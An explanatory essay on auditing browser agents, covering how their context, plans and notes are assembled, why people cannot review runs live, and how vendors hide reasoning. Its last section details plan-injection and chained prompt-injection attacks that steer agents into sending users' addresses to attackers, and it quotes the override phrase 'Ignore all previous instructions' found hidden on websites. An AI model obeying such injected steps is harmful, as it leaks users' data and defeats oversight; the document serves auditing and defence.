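# Auditing what browser agents plan, note and read when people cannot review it all

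## What does a browser agent hold in its context while it works?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on websites by reading pages and then clicking, typing or navigating. Unlike a chatbot that only describes hotels in York, it can open the booking site, fill in the dates and book a room. Most browser agents consist of a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions in the browser. Browser agents use the same buttons and forms as human visitors, so they can work on websites that offer them no special connection. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists job applications, shopping returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms among the tasks that commercial agents have already demonstrated.

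While it works, a browser agent reads and writes a lot of text that its user never reads. Anyone who later wants to know why it chose one hotel over another, or whether a web page misled it, has to work from that text. A run is everything one agent reads, writes and does on one task. It consists of repeated steps, and in each step the agent reads the page, decides what to do and acts. The context is all the text and images that the model receives at a step.

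Browser agent products change quickly. OpenAI announced its Atlas web browser on 21 October 2025, when Perplexity already had a rival in Comet (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). Atlas could carry out tasks for its user, but *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (The Next Web, 2026) described its retirement nine months later. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the closing date, and its help page *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome. According to Android Authority (2026), the desktop app has a browser with multiple tabs and a password manager, and ChatGPT's Work mode has a browser that runs in the cloud. Researchers mostly study open-source agents such as Browser-use and Agent-E, because anyone can inspect how these agents assemble their context.

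### The loop, and why it needs a written memory

At each step, the software captures the state of the browser and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a particular button. The software performs the action through a browser automation tool and captures the resulting page. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Cheong and colleagues call it the observe–plan–act cycle and find it in every kind of web agent, whether the agent launches its own browser, runs in an extension or appears as an overlay on the page.

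An agent can capture a page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is the outline of a page that browsers build for screen readers. Many agents combine these. Raw pages are often too large to use. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) puts the YouTube home page at about 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with every element and attribute included. Agents therefore use code to select parts of the page for the model, and this selection can differ from what a person sees on screen.

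The model's weights stay fixed during a run, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the software sent only the newest page at step 12, the model would have no information about the task, the eleven earlier steps, or the hotel it had already ruled out. The software therefore has to supply the request, the plan and some version of the history with every call. This helps an auditor, because the exact context of a step, together with the model's weights, its settings and the randomness in how it picks words, accounts for all of its output at that step.

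Resending everything gets expensive, though. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes standard browser-control tools that keep every page snapshot in the conversation. With snapshots of 10,000 tokens each, the context grows to over 200,000 tokens by the end of a 20-action task. If the model rereads all the accumulated snapshots at each step, it reads about 2.1 million tokens of snapshots over the run, although providers can reduce the cost by caching text the model has already processed. The paper also warns that irrelevant material in the context makes the model slower and more likely to invent things. Designers therefore have strong reasons to discard material, but they disagree about what to discard.

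### The context as a formula

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, give a compact description. At step t the agent's context is

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

Here p_t is the user's prompt and d_t is outside data, such as web page content. The knowledge k, which stays fixed during the run, includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The history h_t records the interaction so far. The model uses this context to assign probabilities to possible sequences of actions, and in the idealised account the agent takes the most probable one, a_t. The action changes the browser, and an update rule produces the next context, c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t), with the latest events added to the history and new page content in d.

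Agents with a separate planner carry one more item. For Agent-E, Patlan and colleagues add a stored plan to the planner's context. Without the index that they use to number sessions, their formula reads

c_t = (p, d_t, k, h_t, P)

The new item, P, is the plan the agent generated for the session. Sessions in Agent-E are independent of one another, so the agent relies heavily on the stored plan to connect the steps of a long task. P has no step number in the notation, but the planner compares progress with the plan after every step and may change it. A record of "the plan" is therefore ambiguous unless it shows which version the agent was using when it acted.

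Three kinds of material matter for an audit, and they do not correspond exactly to the terms of the formula. Planner state is the agent's current goal, its list of subtasks and its record of progress. The goal starts in p, the list is in P if there is a planner, and the record of progress may be in either P or h. Hidden notes are text that the agent writes for its own use and that the user does not normally see: reasoning, working notes, saved memories and summaries of earlier steps. They enter h once the agent has written them. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts is also called chain of thought.

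Retrieved content is material the agent takes in from outside during a run, such as web pages, emails, files and tool results. It arrives in d but does not stay there. A page snapshot that the software retains becomes part of h at the next step, and so does a price that the agent copies from a page into a note. The note then appears as the agent's own writing, and the formula does not record that a website supplied the price.

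Outsiders can exploit this route through prompt injection, which means placing text in retrieved content to make the agent follow someone other than the user. For instance, a hotel review might include a line telling AI assistants to open another site. This can work because the user's request and the retrieved content reach the model in the same context, and the model has to infer from the text which to obey. Patlan and colleagues also use the term for malicious text in the user's own prompt, which they call direct injection. They focus mainly on plan injection, which alters the stored plan P so that the agent treats an attacker's step as its own.

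Unwelcome material can also build up without an attack. Cheong and colleagues consider a form that asks for information the user never supplied. The agent searches other sources it can reach, such as an order history behind the user's login, and each page it opens is added to its context. By the time it finds the missing information, its context may also contain payment details or other people's names that have nothing to do with the task.

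### Three ways to fill the context

Browser-use has the simplest structure of the three designs here. A single model acts as the controller and chooses each step. According to a copy of its system prompt on the website Glama, which is undated and may be older than the current version, the model receives a history of earlier steps, the user's request, the current address and open tabs, a numbered list of the elements it can click, the visible page text and, optionally, a screenshot with boxes drawn around those elements.

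The model must answer in a fixed format with five fields: its reasoning, a judgement of whether the last action worked, one to three sentences of memory, the next goal, and the action. The history format in the same prompt includes the judgement, the memory, the next goal and the results of actions, but not the reasoning. Under that format, the longest explanation the model writes at each step is missing from what it receives at the next.

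Whether Browser-use has a plan depends on what counts as one. Patlan and colleagues class it as an agent without an explicit planning layer. The prompt on Glama includes instructions to keep a checklist in a file, todo.md, but not to use the file system for tasks of fewer than ten steps. The two accounts may concern different versions. They are compatible even if they don't, because the same model writes the checklist and does the clicking, and no separate planner has to approve changes to the checklist.

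Agent-E has two model-driven components, a planner and a browser navigator. The planner breaks the request into subtasks and passes them to the navigator one at a time. The navigator carries out each subtask, choosing among three views of the page: text only, input fields, or the full set of elements. After each action, ordinary code detects changes to the page and describes them in a sentence, for example that a click has opened a menu. When the subtask ends, the navigator returns a summary to the planner, and the next subtask begins with a new navigator whose chat history is empty.

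This arrangement keeps the clutter of page code away from the planner, as the developers intended, but it also means that most of the planner's information about a website comes from what the navigator wrote. If the navigator's summary leaves out a parking fee, the fee is absent from the planner's context, however prominently the hotel displayed it. Abuelsaad and colleagues tested a 2024 system running on GPT-4 Turbo on 643 tasks across 15 real websites, and counted an average of 25 model calls per task, 6.4 by the planner and 18.6 by the navigator. In that system, a log of the planner alone would omit about three quarters of the calls.

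*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) presents SuperBrowser, an agent based on the observation that people browsing for a hotel forget nearly everything about the previous page. An orchestrator decides what type of task it has been given, a planner reviews progress every four steps by default, and a worker picks the actions. All three share a ledger, a structured record with named slots for the goal, the plan, the current subgoal, the last three steps, facts, dead ends, checkpoints and short free-form notes. Each fact has a category, and the categories include "identity" and "credential", so the ledger can hold sensitive material.

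Before every model call, a clean-up routine trims the live context. It keeps the two newest screenshots and replaces older ones with a text marker, leaving their captions. It shortens each old failure to one line and records it as a dead end. It removes the reasoning from all but the three most recent model messages, and once the conversation passes 30 messages, it empties messages older than the last five turns. Files on disk still hold the older steps, and the developers say these files are enough to reconstruct the run.

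The worker receives only the ledger's active subgoal, last three outcomes, five most recently used facts and dead ends for the current address, while the orchestrator receives the whole ledger. A single run therefore contains several different contexts, and an auditor has to determine which one a given click was based on.

Mostafa and Saha report that on one twenty-step shopping task the clean-up held the context between roughly 11,000 and 22,000 tokens, against about 80,000 without it. In another run, of 41 rounds, the context averaged around 53,500 tokens per round. The ledger, which summarizes the agent's state, made up about 1,080 of those tokens, or 2 percent of what the model received. The developers measured their own system on single tasks and have not yet tested the effect of removing each mechanism separately, so these figures illustrate the design but prove little about its benefits.

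Compaction means replacing a long history with a shorter version so that the run can continue. Agents often do this when the history reaches a certain size. *Building an internal agent*, an engineering account of a general agent rather than a browser agent, describes a system that compacts its history when a message pushes it past 80 percent of the context window, the largest input the model accepts. *Building Browser Agents* combines compression of the history with a rule that keeps only the latest page snapshot, and trims that snapshot too. The Browser Use documentation describes a setting that keeps only a fixed number of the most recent steps in the model's memory. Without it, the agent keeps every step.

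A reviewer can notice that steps were cut from the context by counting them, but a model-written summary fills the gap with new text, which the agent then relies on in later steps as if it were the history itself.

An agent's notes matter more when its context holds less of its history. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, the BrowserGym agent gives a reason and an action at each step, and adds a memory entry when necessary. The next step's input includes the past reasons, actions and memory entries. If an agent sees a price on page 2 and will need it on page 9, it has to write the price down on page 2.

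### A hotel search in four steps

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to find a hotel in York for Friday night, with parking, for under £120 in total. The agent keeps a short plan and writes notes like those in Browser-use's memory field. (The prompt on Glama would not allow a checklist file for so short a task, but the example includes a plan to show planner state.) The user can watch the browser window and reads the final message, but cannot see the plan or the notes.

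| Step | Page text the agent takes in | Plan after the step | Note it writes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search form, cookie notice, advertisement for car hire | Search York: under way. Filter for parking, compare total prices, report: to do | "Search form is open. Enter York and Friday's date." | The form fills in and submits |
| 2 | 48 hotels with prices and ratings, filter menu | Search: done. Filter: under way | "48 results. Parking filter not yet on." | A tick appears beside "Parking" |
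| 3 | 9 hotels with a parking symbol | Filter: done. Compare: under way | "Cheapest: Hotel A £89, Hotel B £104. Parking fees unknown." | The page for Hotel A opens |
| 4 | Hotel A's description, house rules, 40 guest reviews, "Parking £18 per night" | Compare: done. Report: done | "Hotel A comes to £107 with parking. Hotel B not checked." | Hotel A's page, then the message "Hotel A has a room for £89, plus £18 for parking." |

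At the fourth step, p is still the original request, and the standing instructions in k have not changed. The page d is now the one for Hotel A, including 40 reviews by strangers, any of which could contain an injected instruction. The history h holds the notes and actions from the first three steps, and P holds the plan. Unless the software keeps old snapshots, the list of nine hotels is no longer in the context, and only a note with two names and two prices remains from it.

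The answer meets the request, and nothing the user saw was wrong. But Hotel B would have been £3 cheaper if its parking was free, and the agent never checked. The plan marks the comparison as done, and the agent recorded that it was incomplete only in its last note, not in its final message. A reviewer who saw only the plan and the answer would pass this run, but the notes would lead them to ask about Hotel B's parking fee. To find out what it was, they would need Hotel B's page, which the agent never opened and which may show a different fee by then.

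The same search would leave different traces in the other two designs. In Agent-E, the navigator would read Hotel A's page and send back a summary, and the remark about Hotel B would reach the planner only if the summary included it. In SuperBrowser, the two prices would probably go into the ledger as facts, each with the number of the step it came from. The ledger's list of recent steps would drop the first step once the fourth was recorded, but a reviewer could still find the first step in a file on disk.

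## Why can a person not read it as it happens?

The invented hotel search has four steps and four one-line notes, so a reviewer could follow it without much trouble. Longer runs contain more text than anyone can read as it happens, and some of what the model receives never appears on the screen. The companies that run the models also withhold part of the text, and people pay less attention to the rest as the work becomes routine.

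### Twenty hours of reading for twenty minutes of work

Suppose a run has forty steps and the agent takes in 10,000 new tokens at each. These figures are illustrative, although 10,000 tokens is also the size of page snapshot that *Building Browser Agents* uses in its cost example. The run then brings in

40 × 10,000 = 400,000 tokens

A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 400,000 tokens is about 300,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 20 hours to read that much. If the agent finishes in 20 minutes, the person would have to read sixty times faster to keep up.

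Smaller numbers lead to the same conclusion. Twenty steps with 3,000 new tokens each make 60,000 tokens, or about 45,000 words, which still take three hours to read. The word count and reading time are rough estimates, because page code splits into tokens differently from prose and people read it more slowly.

Most measurements of real runs count the model's total input, which was about 2.2 million tokens in the 41-round SuperBrowser run that Mostafa and Saha reported. Reading that much would take 110 hours. Much of it is the same text sent again, so the total overstates the amount of new material. But an auditor can't simply ignore the repeats, because a page in the model's input at step 10 may be gone by step 14.

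The agent's reasoning adds more text to read. OpenAI says its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's complexity. At 1,000 tokens a step, forty steps would add two hours of reading.

A supervisor could read only the agent's notes during the run, since forty notes of thirty words each come to 1,200 words and take about five minutes to read. But the notes are the agent's account of the pages, and that account may be wrong. Most of the volume is retrieved content, and much of that is menus, advertisements and legal notices. An injected instruction may be a single sentence in the fortieth hotel review, and a supervisor who skips the reviews will miss it.

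### The screen shows a different page from the one the model reads

The model receives whatever the agent's software extracts from a page, which can differ from what the browser draws. A person watching the browser window can take in a page at a glance, but may not see what the model received.

*Hidden prompts in HTML*, a blog post by the web-data company Dataprovider.com, lists ways a page can contain text that visitors don't see. The page's author can put white text on a white background, shrink the font size to zero or place text outside the visible area. Text can also go in comments in the page code, descriptions attached to images, or metadata that browsers don't normally display.

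What an AI browser processes depends on how it captures the page, so the post is too broad in saying that AI browsers process everything on it. Raw HTML includes comments and invisible text. An accessibility tree normally omits comments, but it includes image descriptions and can include off-screen text, because blind users need both. A screenshot contains only what the browser draws, which may include text too faint for a person to notice. An auditor therefore has to know how the agent captured the page to tell which hidden text could have reached the model.

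Dataprovider.com searched its index for the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" and found dozens of active websites with instructions aimed at AI systems. Many were jokes by web developers, but some restaurant and hospitality sites had hidden text that appeared designed to influence AI-written reviews and summaries. A few pages had instructions for AI systems to send cryptocurrency to particular addresses. The count began to climb in July 2024 and kept growing through 2025. A search for one phrase can pick up pages that only quote it, and it misses instructions worded differently. These results are good evidence that hidden instructions exist on the kind of site a hotel-booking agent visits, but they can't establish how common the instructions are or how often agents obey them.

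A person watching the screen may also see things that the model does not. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* describes how the model Claude controls a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot, and the developer's software carries them out in order. The software need only send back "OK" for the click and the typing, so Claude may receive no image until the last action. If a warning appears after the click and disappears before the screenshot, the person watching sees it but Claude doesn't.

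Small print can have the same effect. Developers may scale screenshots down before sending them to Claude, which can ask for a full-resolution view of one region when the text is too small to read. If it doesn't ask, the user may be able to read a line such as "Parking £18 per night" that the model can't.

To explain a click, an auditor therefore needs the context, meaning the text and images that the software sent to the model. A video of the screen does not record this, though it can show what a visitor would have seen, which matters in a dispute over a price.

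### What the companies return, encrypt and drop

Most developers of browser agents do not run the model themselves. Their software sends the context to a vendor, the company that hosts the model, and receives the output through an API, the interface for such requests. The developer can record everything it sends, but how much of the output it can record depends on the vendor.

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Developers can opt in to a summary, but for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to reasoning in Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, but developers can receive a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the API omits the summary unless the developer requests it.

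By default, a developer using one of these Claude models gets an empty text field and a "signature", which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character signature and no text.

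AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. OpenAI makes raw reasoning available for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which developers can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". A researcher who needs complete reasoning can build an agent on an open-weight model, but the results may not hold for the hosted models that most people use.

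The companies explain their use of summaries only briefly. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes it to safety, and Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI also removes encrypted reasoning from a conversation in some cases to guard against distillation, which means training one model to imitate another from its output. Detailed reasoning would be valuable to a competitor and to anyone who wanted a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a fair argument against publishing the text to every customer, but a weaker one against showing it to an auditor under contract, who could read it on the vendor's premises without taking a copy.

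The main problem for an outside auditor is seeing only a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but an outsider can't check it against the full reasoning. In the hotel search, the important remark was "Hotel B not checked", which a summary might leave out as a minor detail. The auditor can learn how much reasoning there was, because developers pay for every token of it and OpenAI reports the exact number. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the ordinary answer may not work, because the API for several recent Claude models may refuse the request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

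Encryption also makes experiments harder. Suppose an auditor suspects that one sentence in a guest review led the agent to choose Hotel A. The auditor could test this by deleting the sentence, rerunning the agent from that step and checking whether it still chooses Hotel A. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes any reasoning that follows an edited tool result. Anthropic says that on newer Claude models, changing earlier messages produces an error for affected accounts unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning that came after the change. The rerun would then lack both the sentence and that reasoning, so if the agent chose differently, the auditor could not tell which omission was responsible.

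An auditor working from a copy of the developer's logs would also have to run the test inside the developer's account. OpenAI drops reasoning from another organisation's account, and the encrypted reasoning of some Claude models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one.

### Reasoning that stays after the turn ends

The vendors also decide how long the model keeps its reasoning. They define a turn as everything from a user's message to the end of the model's complete reply, including the tool calls in between. A browser run with a single request can therefore be one turn, and the reasoning can stay in the context throughout if the developer's software sends it back at each step. The vendor's rule for reasoning from earlier turns applies once the user adds a second request, such as "Now book it."

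By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive the reasoning from earlier turns, which OpenAI models released before them did not. Anthropic keeps that reasoning for its recent models, starting with version 4.5 of Claude Opus and version 4.6 of Claude Sonnet. Older Claude models lose it when the next turn begins.

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, proved a result that helps to explain why this matters. They considered an agent that receives only the public conversation. Its reply at round t follows a probability distribution

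y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

where H_{t−1} is the public history and x_t is the user's latest message. In Hangman, the agent is supposed to pick a secret word and answer guesses about it. Suppose "cat" and "cot" both fit the history, and the player guesses the letter A. The correct answer is yes for one word and no for the other. But the agent's input is the same in both cases, so its probabilities are the same too, and it cannot be sure of giving the right answer in both. An agent of this kind can't guarantee that it will keep a word secret and also stay consistent with it.

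Baldelli and colleagues treat the loss of reasoning between turns as a defect and propose giving agents a private memory. But this loss helped auditors, because anything a model carried into the next turn had to be in messages, notes or files that the developer could record. Newer models can carry reasoning forward in encrypted form, so an intention formed in one turn can influence the next without appearing anywhere the developer can read.

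### Compacted history

The two vendors compact history differently. OpenAI returns a shortened history that includes an encrypted item, which the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to an account quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one form of the feature keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the earlier assistant messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. For a browser agent, the tool results include the pages it has read.

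The developer could read all of this material except the reasoning before compaction, and can keep a copy. But OpenAI suggests dropping items older than the latest compaction to make requests smaller and faster. A developer who does this without saving the old items elsewhere is left with a history that only OpenAI can decrypt.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes on the server. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API returns this summary in a block, and summarizing starts by default at 150,000 tokens. An agent that kept every page in the forty-step example would reach that point at about step 15. The default instruction, which developers can replace, is to write down anything helpful for continuing, including the state of the task and the next steps. It does not include listing what the summary leaves out.

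Compaction often happens when no user is taking part. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of recorded coding-agent sessions, tool use rather than a user's message triggered 82.5 percent of compactions in OpenAI's Codex and 67 percent in Claude. Browser agents may behave differently, but they also make long series of tool calls for a single request.

Professional evaluators face the same choice between convenience and readability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes model-testing software that can either use a vendor's own compaction or ask a model for a summary. The vendor's compaction saves a lot of tokens, but with an OpenAI model the evaluator can't read the result.

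Even a complete log of what a developer sent may differ from what the model had in its context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results from the history before the prompt reaches Claude. The log would still contain Hotel A's page after the setting had removed it from the model's context.

The table below covers agents built by an independent developer on a model that another company hosts. If one company builds the agent and hosts the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has the access listed in both columns.

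| Material | User | Developer | Vendor | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page as drawn on the screen | Yes, while watching | If its software records the screen | Only the screenshots sent to the model | If the developer recorded it and shares it |
| Page content sent to the model | Not normally | Yes | Yes | From the developer's logs |
| Plan and notes written as ordinary output | Not normally | Yes | Yes | From the developer's logs |
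| Raw reasoning | No | Encrypted copy at most | Can decrypt it | Only if the vendor grants access |
| Summary of the reasoning | If the product displays it | If it asked for one | Yes | If the developer asked for one and kept it |
| History after OpenAI's compaction | No | Encrypted item, plus any items retained or saved | Can decrypt it | Only the readable items that the developer kept |
| History after Anthropic's compaction | Not normally | Summary, plus any older items it saved | Yes | From the developer's logs |

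The vendor's column describes what the vendor can read while it handles a request. How long the vendor keeps that material depends on its agreement with the developer, and privacy rules may limit who can look at it.

The developer has to decide before the run whether to turn on Claude's summaries of its reasoning. If they are off, the developer has no readable account of the reasoning afterwards, and only Anthropic could recover one. The plan and notes are easier to preserve because an agent such as Browser-use writes them as ordinary output. An auditor who can see only the developer's records will know much more about the pages and the notes than about the reasoning that connected them.

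### People who supervise agents miss things they could have seen

Even complete access would not guarantee good supervision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) argues that people who supervise computer-using agents must be able to find unwanted behaviour and respond to it effectively, and focuses on how they locate and define errors. A user who senses that a hotel search has gone wrong still has to work out where in forty steps the error happened and what the agent should have done instead.

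Most of the evidence on how well people manage this comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work could contain silent defects, which give no obvious sign that they are there. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They caught defects substantially more often in some tasks than in others, but their confidence stayed about the same.

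The study separates three kinds of oversight. Roughly, perceived oversight is how well people believe they are checking, behavioural oversight is what they do, and effective oversight is whether what they do can reveal the fault. A company that counted clicks or reading time would be measuring behavioural oversight. A user who opens Hotel A's page and confirms the price has checked something, but that check can't reveal whether Hotel B was cheaper.

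Web tasks may be easier to review than code because most people understand a hotel booking better than a program, and may notice a wrong date at once. They may also be harder to review, because a website may have changed its price by tomorrow, while a programmer can run the code again then and get the same result.

Permission requests are supposed to draw attention to the steps that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners about how they answer such requests. One participant was quite concerned about permissions at first, but paid less attention as similar requests kept appearing. Another often approved them without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". A third participant had become more cautious because of stories about agents going wrong. Participants generally watched more closely when they thought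 the risk was higher.

One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The complaint is reasonable, because an agent doesn't save much trouble if the user has to study all forty steps it takes. Such interviews explain why attention fades, but they can't establish what share of harmful requests people approve. Measuring that would require an experiment in which the researchers knew the correct answer to each request.

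Short progress reports could make live supervision less tiring. Several recent Claude models can write notes between tool calls for the person watching, and Anthropic lets developers display these notes while the reasoning stays hidden. However, the model can skip any note, and it writes fewer in long series of tool calls and when set to work harder. The user of a long run would therefore get fewer reports when there was more to follow. The user also sees only a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two.

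### Whether a few confirmations are enough

Defenders of human oversight can reply that nobody needs to watch continuously. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers supervise coding agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it live, and review the result afterwards. The first two happen before the agent does most of its work. If a user tells the agent never to spend more than £120 and ordinary software enforces that limit, it holds for all forty steps and the user doesn't have to look for violations.

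The same reasoning supports asking for confirmation only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, as Chrome does for some of its agent's actions. If the agent asks before every click, the one important request arrives among thirty-nine trivial ones, and the user may already have formed the habit that the interviewees described. If it asks once, before payment, the user has more reason to read the request. For the hotel, the request could show the name, date, total with parking and cancellation terms, which a person can compare with the original task in a few seconds.

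I think this reply is right about many mistakes, such as the wrong date, the wrong city or a price over the limit. But it assumes the person can judge the action from what the request shows. A payment request for Hotel A at £107 would look correct because it meets every condition the user set, and it wouldn't mention Hotel B. The request would also come too late to prevent harm that occurs before the payment, for example if the agent had already typed the user's phone number into a form on another site.

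Dhanorkar also describes developers treating test results as guarantees that the code is correct, a habit that can undermine even well-placed checks. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests too and still missed defects that the tests did not cover. A browser user might rely in the same way on a tick beside "Parking", which confirms that the filter is on but not that the price includes the fee.

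The software also has to ask for confirmation at the right time. Claude can return several actions in one reply, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each action runs. If the software asked only once per reply, a user who approved a click on "Reserve" could also be approving a later click on "Pay now".

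## What happens when a plan, a note or a page is corrupted and nobody looks?

A confirmation request shows the user an action, but not the text that led the agent to propose it. If an attacker has tampered with that text, the action can still look reasonable. The attacker might plant an instruction on a page before the agent reads it, add a false entry to the memory the agent loads for a new task, or insert a step into the plan while the agent is following it. These attacks leave traces in different places. A reviewer who kept every page the agent read can find a malicious hotel review among them, but those pages won't show that an attacker edited the plan.

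Most of the evidence comes from security researchers' own attacks on agents. One controlled experiment measured how often attacks that corrupted an agent's plan succeeded, but it used models that are now old. Researchers later demonstrated attacks on newer commercial products but gave no success rates.

### Inserting a step into the plan

In their study of June 2025, Patlan and colleagues attacked Agent-E and Browser-use. With the attacker's text added to the stored plan, the context of Agent-E's planner becomes

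c*_t = (p, d_t, k, h_t, P ⊕ δ)

Here δ is the text the attacker adds, and ⊕ means inserting it into the plan P. The researchers assumed the attacker could write to the agent's stored context but not change the user's request, the web pages, the standing instructions or the agent's code. A reviewer who checked those four would find them unchanged.

Agent-E has some protection because its planner compares each step with the user's request, so the researchers tried three kinds of injected step. The crudest was unrelated to the task, such as sending the user's address to an outside site during a recipe search. A "task-aligned" injection stayed on the subject, for instance by recommending a particular grocery app for the recipe's ingredients. A "context-chained" injection supplied a reason for the harmful step, so that each step seemed to follow from the one before. For a user who only wanted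 a recipe, the injected steps were to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and then send the address to a website.

The first test covered four categories of attack on Agent-E, with 15 cases per category and five attempts per case. Task-aligned injections succeeded in 94.7 percent of attempts on opinion tasks, 78.7 percent on advertising tasks and 18.7 percent on factual tasks. Unrelated injections succeeded in 70.7 percent of attempts on opinion tasks, but never on factual ones.

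In the privacy category, the attacker wanted the agent to send out personal details such as an address or date of birth. Unrelated injections always failed, task-aligned ones succeeded in 35.6 percent of attempts, and context-chained ones in 53.3 percent. The chained attack was therefore about one and a half times as successful as the task-aligned one. The difference is 17.7 percentage points, not a 17.7 percent increase as stated in the abstract.

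The ranking of the categories is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which are less precise than they look. Each category has only 15 cases, so a single case accounts for almost seven percentage points, and five attempts at the same case are not independent tests. The privacy figures also don't fit the stated design of 15 cases tried five times each. No whole number of successes out of 75 attempts gives 35.6 percent, whereas 16 out of 45 does.

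A plausible reason for the gap between opinions and facts is that an agent with a plan to name the United States as the most populous country will come across pages that contradict that answer, while no page can settle which technology product was the most influential. The agent could even be steered into naming Rebecca Black's song "Friday".

A manipulated opinion is also hard for reviewers to recognise as wrong. Suppose someone adds "recommend Hotel C" to the plan for the York search. The user receives a recommendation for a real hotel, and checking its price and parking would not expose the manipulation, since both could be correct.

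### Why relevance is a weak test

To explain why the chained injections worked better, Patlan and colleagues compared the meanings of the texts involved. They used a model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

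A value close to 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. Chained injections stayed fairly close to the user's task and came closer to the attacker's goal than task-aligned injections did. The comparison used only a fifth of the tasks in the researchers' second test, so it illustrates the explanation but does not prove it.

If the explanation holds, a simple monitor that flags steps unrelated to the request would catch the injections that Agent-E's planner already rejects. It would be much less likely to catch a step that looks up the user's address to find a nearby restaurant.

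### Prompt defences and the stored plan

The second test used 45 tasks, five from each of nine domains in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. In every task, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an untrusted site. A language model wrote each injection to fit what the agent was doing at the time. Without defences, prompt injection and plan injection each succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on both agents.

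The researchers then added two defences to the agents' prompts. One wrapped retrieved content in tags and told the agent to treat everything inside them as data. The other warned the agent against misusing its tools. On Agent-E, these defences made prompt injection succeed far less often, even when the attacker inserted text at every retrieval. But a single plan injection, made when the planner wrote its first plan, still succeeded in 46 percent of cases.

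Browser-use has no separate planner, so the researchers wrote to its memory instead, and the success rate reached 63 percent. Simpler injections also did better on Browser-use than on Agent-E. Task-aligned ones succeeded in 31 percent of cases on Browser-use and 20.6 percent on Agent-E, and even unrelated ones succeeded in 19 percent on Browser-use. A planner that checks steps against the request appears to help, although the two agents differ in other ways too.

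The defences failed against plan injection because their tags mark only web content as data. The plan sits outside the tags, where the agent's own instructions normally appear. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the defences weren't designed to protect stored plans and the attacker had write access that a hostile website normally lacks. It shows that securing web content leaves the plan open to attack, but it can't show that plan injection is the greater danger in practice.

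The risk that someone corrupts an agent's stored plan depends on how easily an outsider can reach it. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get in through poorly protected files on the user's computer, a cloud service that stores the context for the developer, or a compromised browser extension. They cite a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and access keys that was found open to the public in January 2025. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that an extension could take over the Gemini panel in Chrome, and Google fixed the flaw in January 2026. Both cases make it more believable that an attacker could gain write access to a stored plan, but neither involved anyone altering one.

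The 46 percent figure comes from a model and an agent that both date from 2024, and a current agent could do much better. The researchers used GPT-4o for Agent-E's planner and Browser-use's controller, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for navigation. They mention "initial experiments" suggesting that stronger reasoning models may resist better, but give no figures. Researchers later succeeded in attacking more recent commercial products through pages and memories, but those attacks did not rely on editing a stored plan.

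To detect that a plan was edited, an auditor needs both the plan the model wrote and the plan the software sent back to it at the next call. If the second contains a step that the first does not, and the agent's own code did not add it, someone changed the plan in between. If the log stored only the current plan, the attacker's step would look like the agent's own. The comparison is reliable only if the log is stored separately from the plan, because an attacker who can edit the plan may also be able to edit a log kept in the same place.

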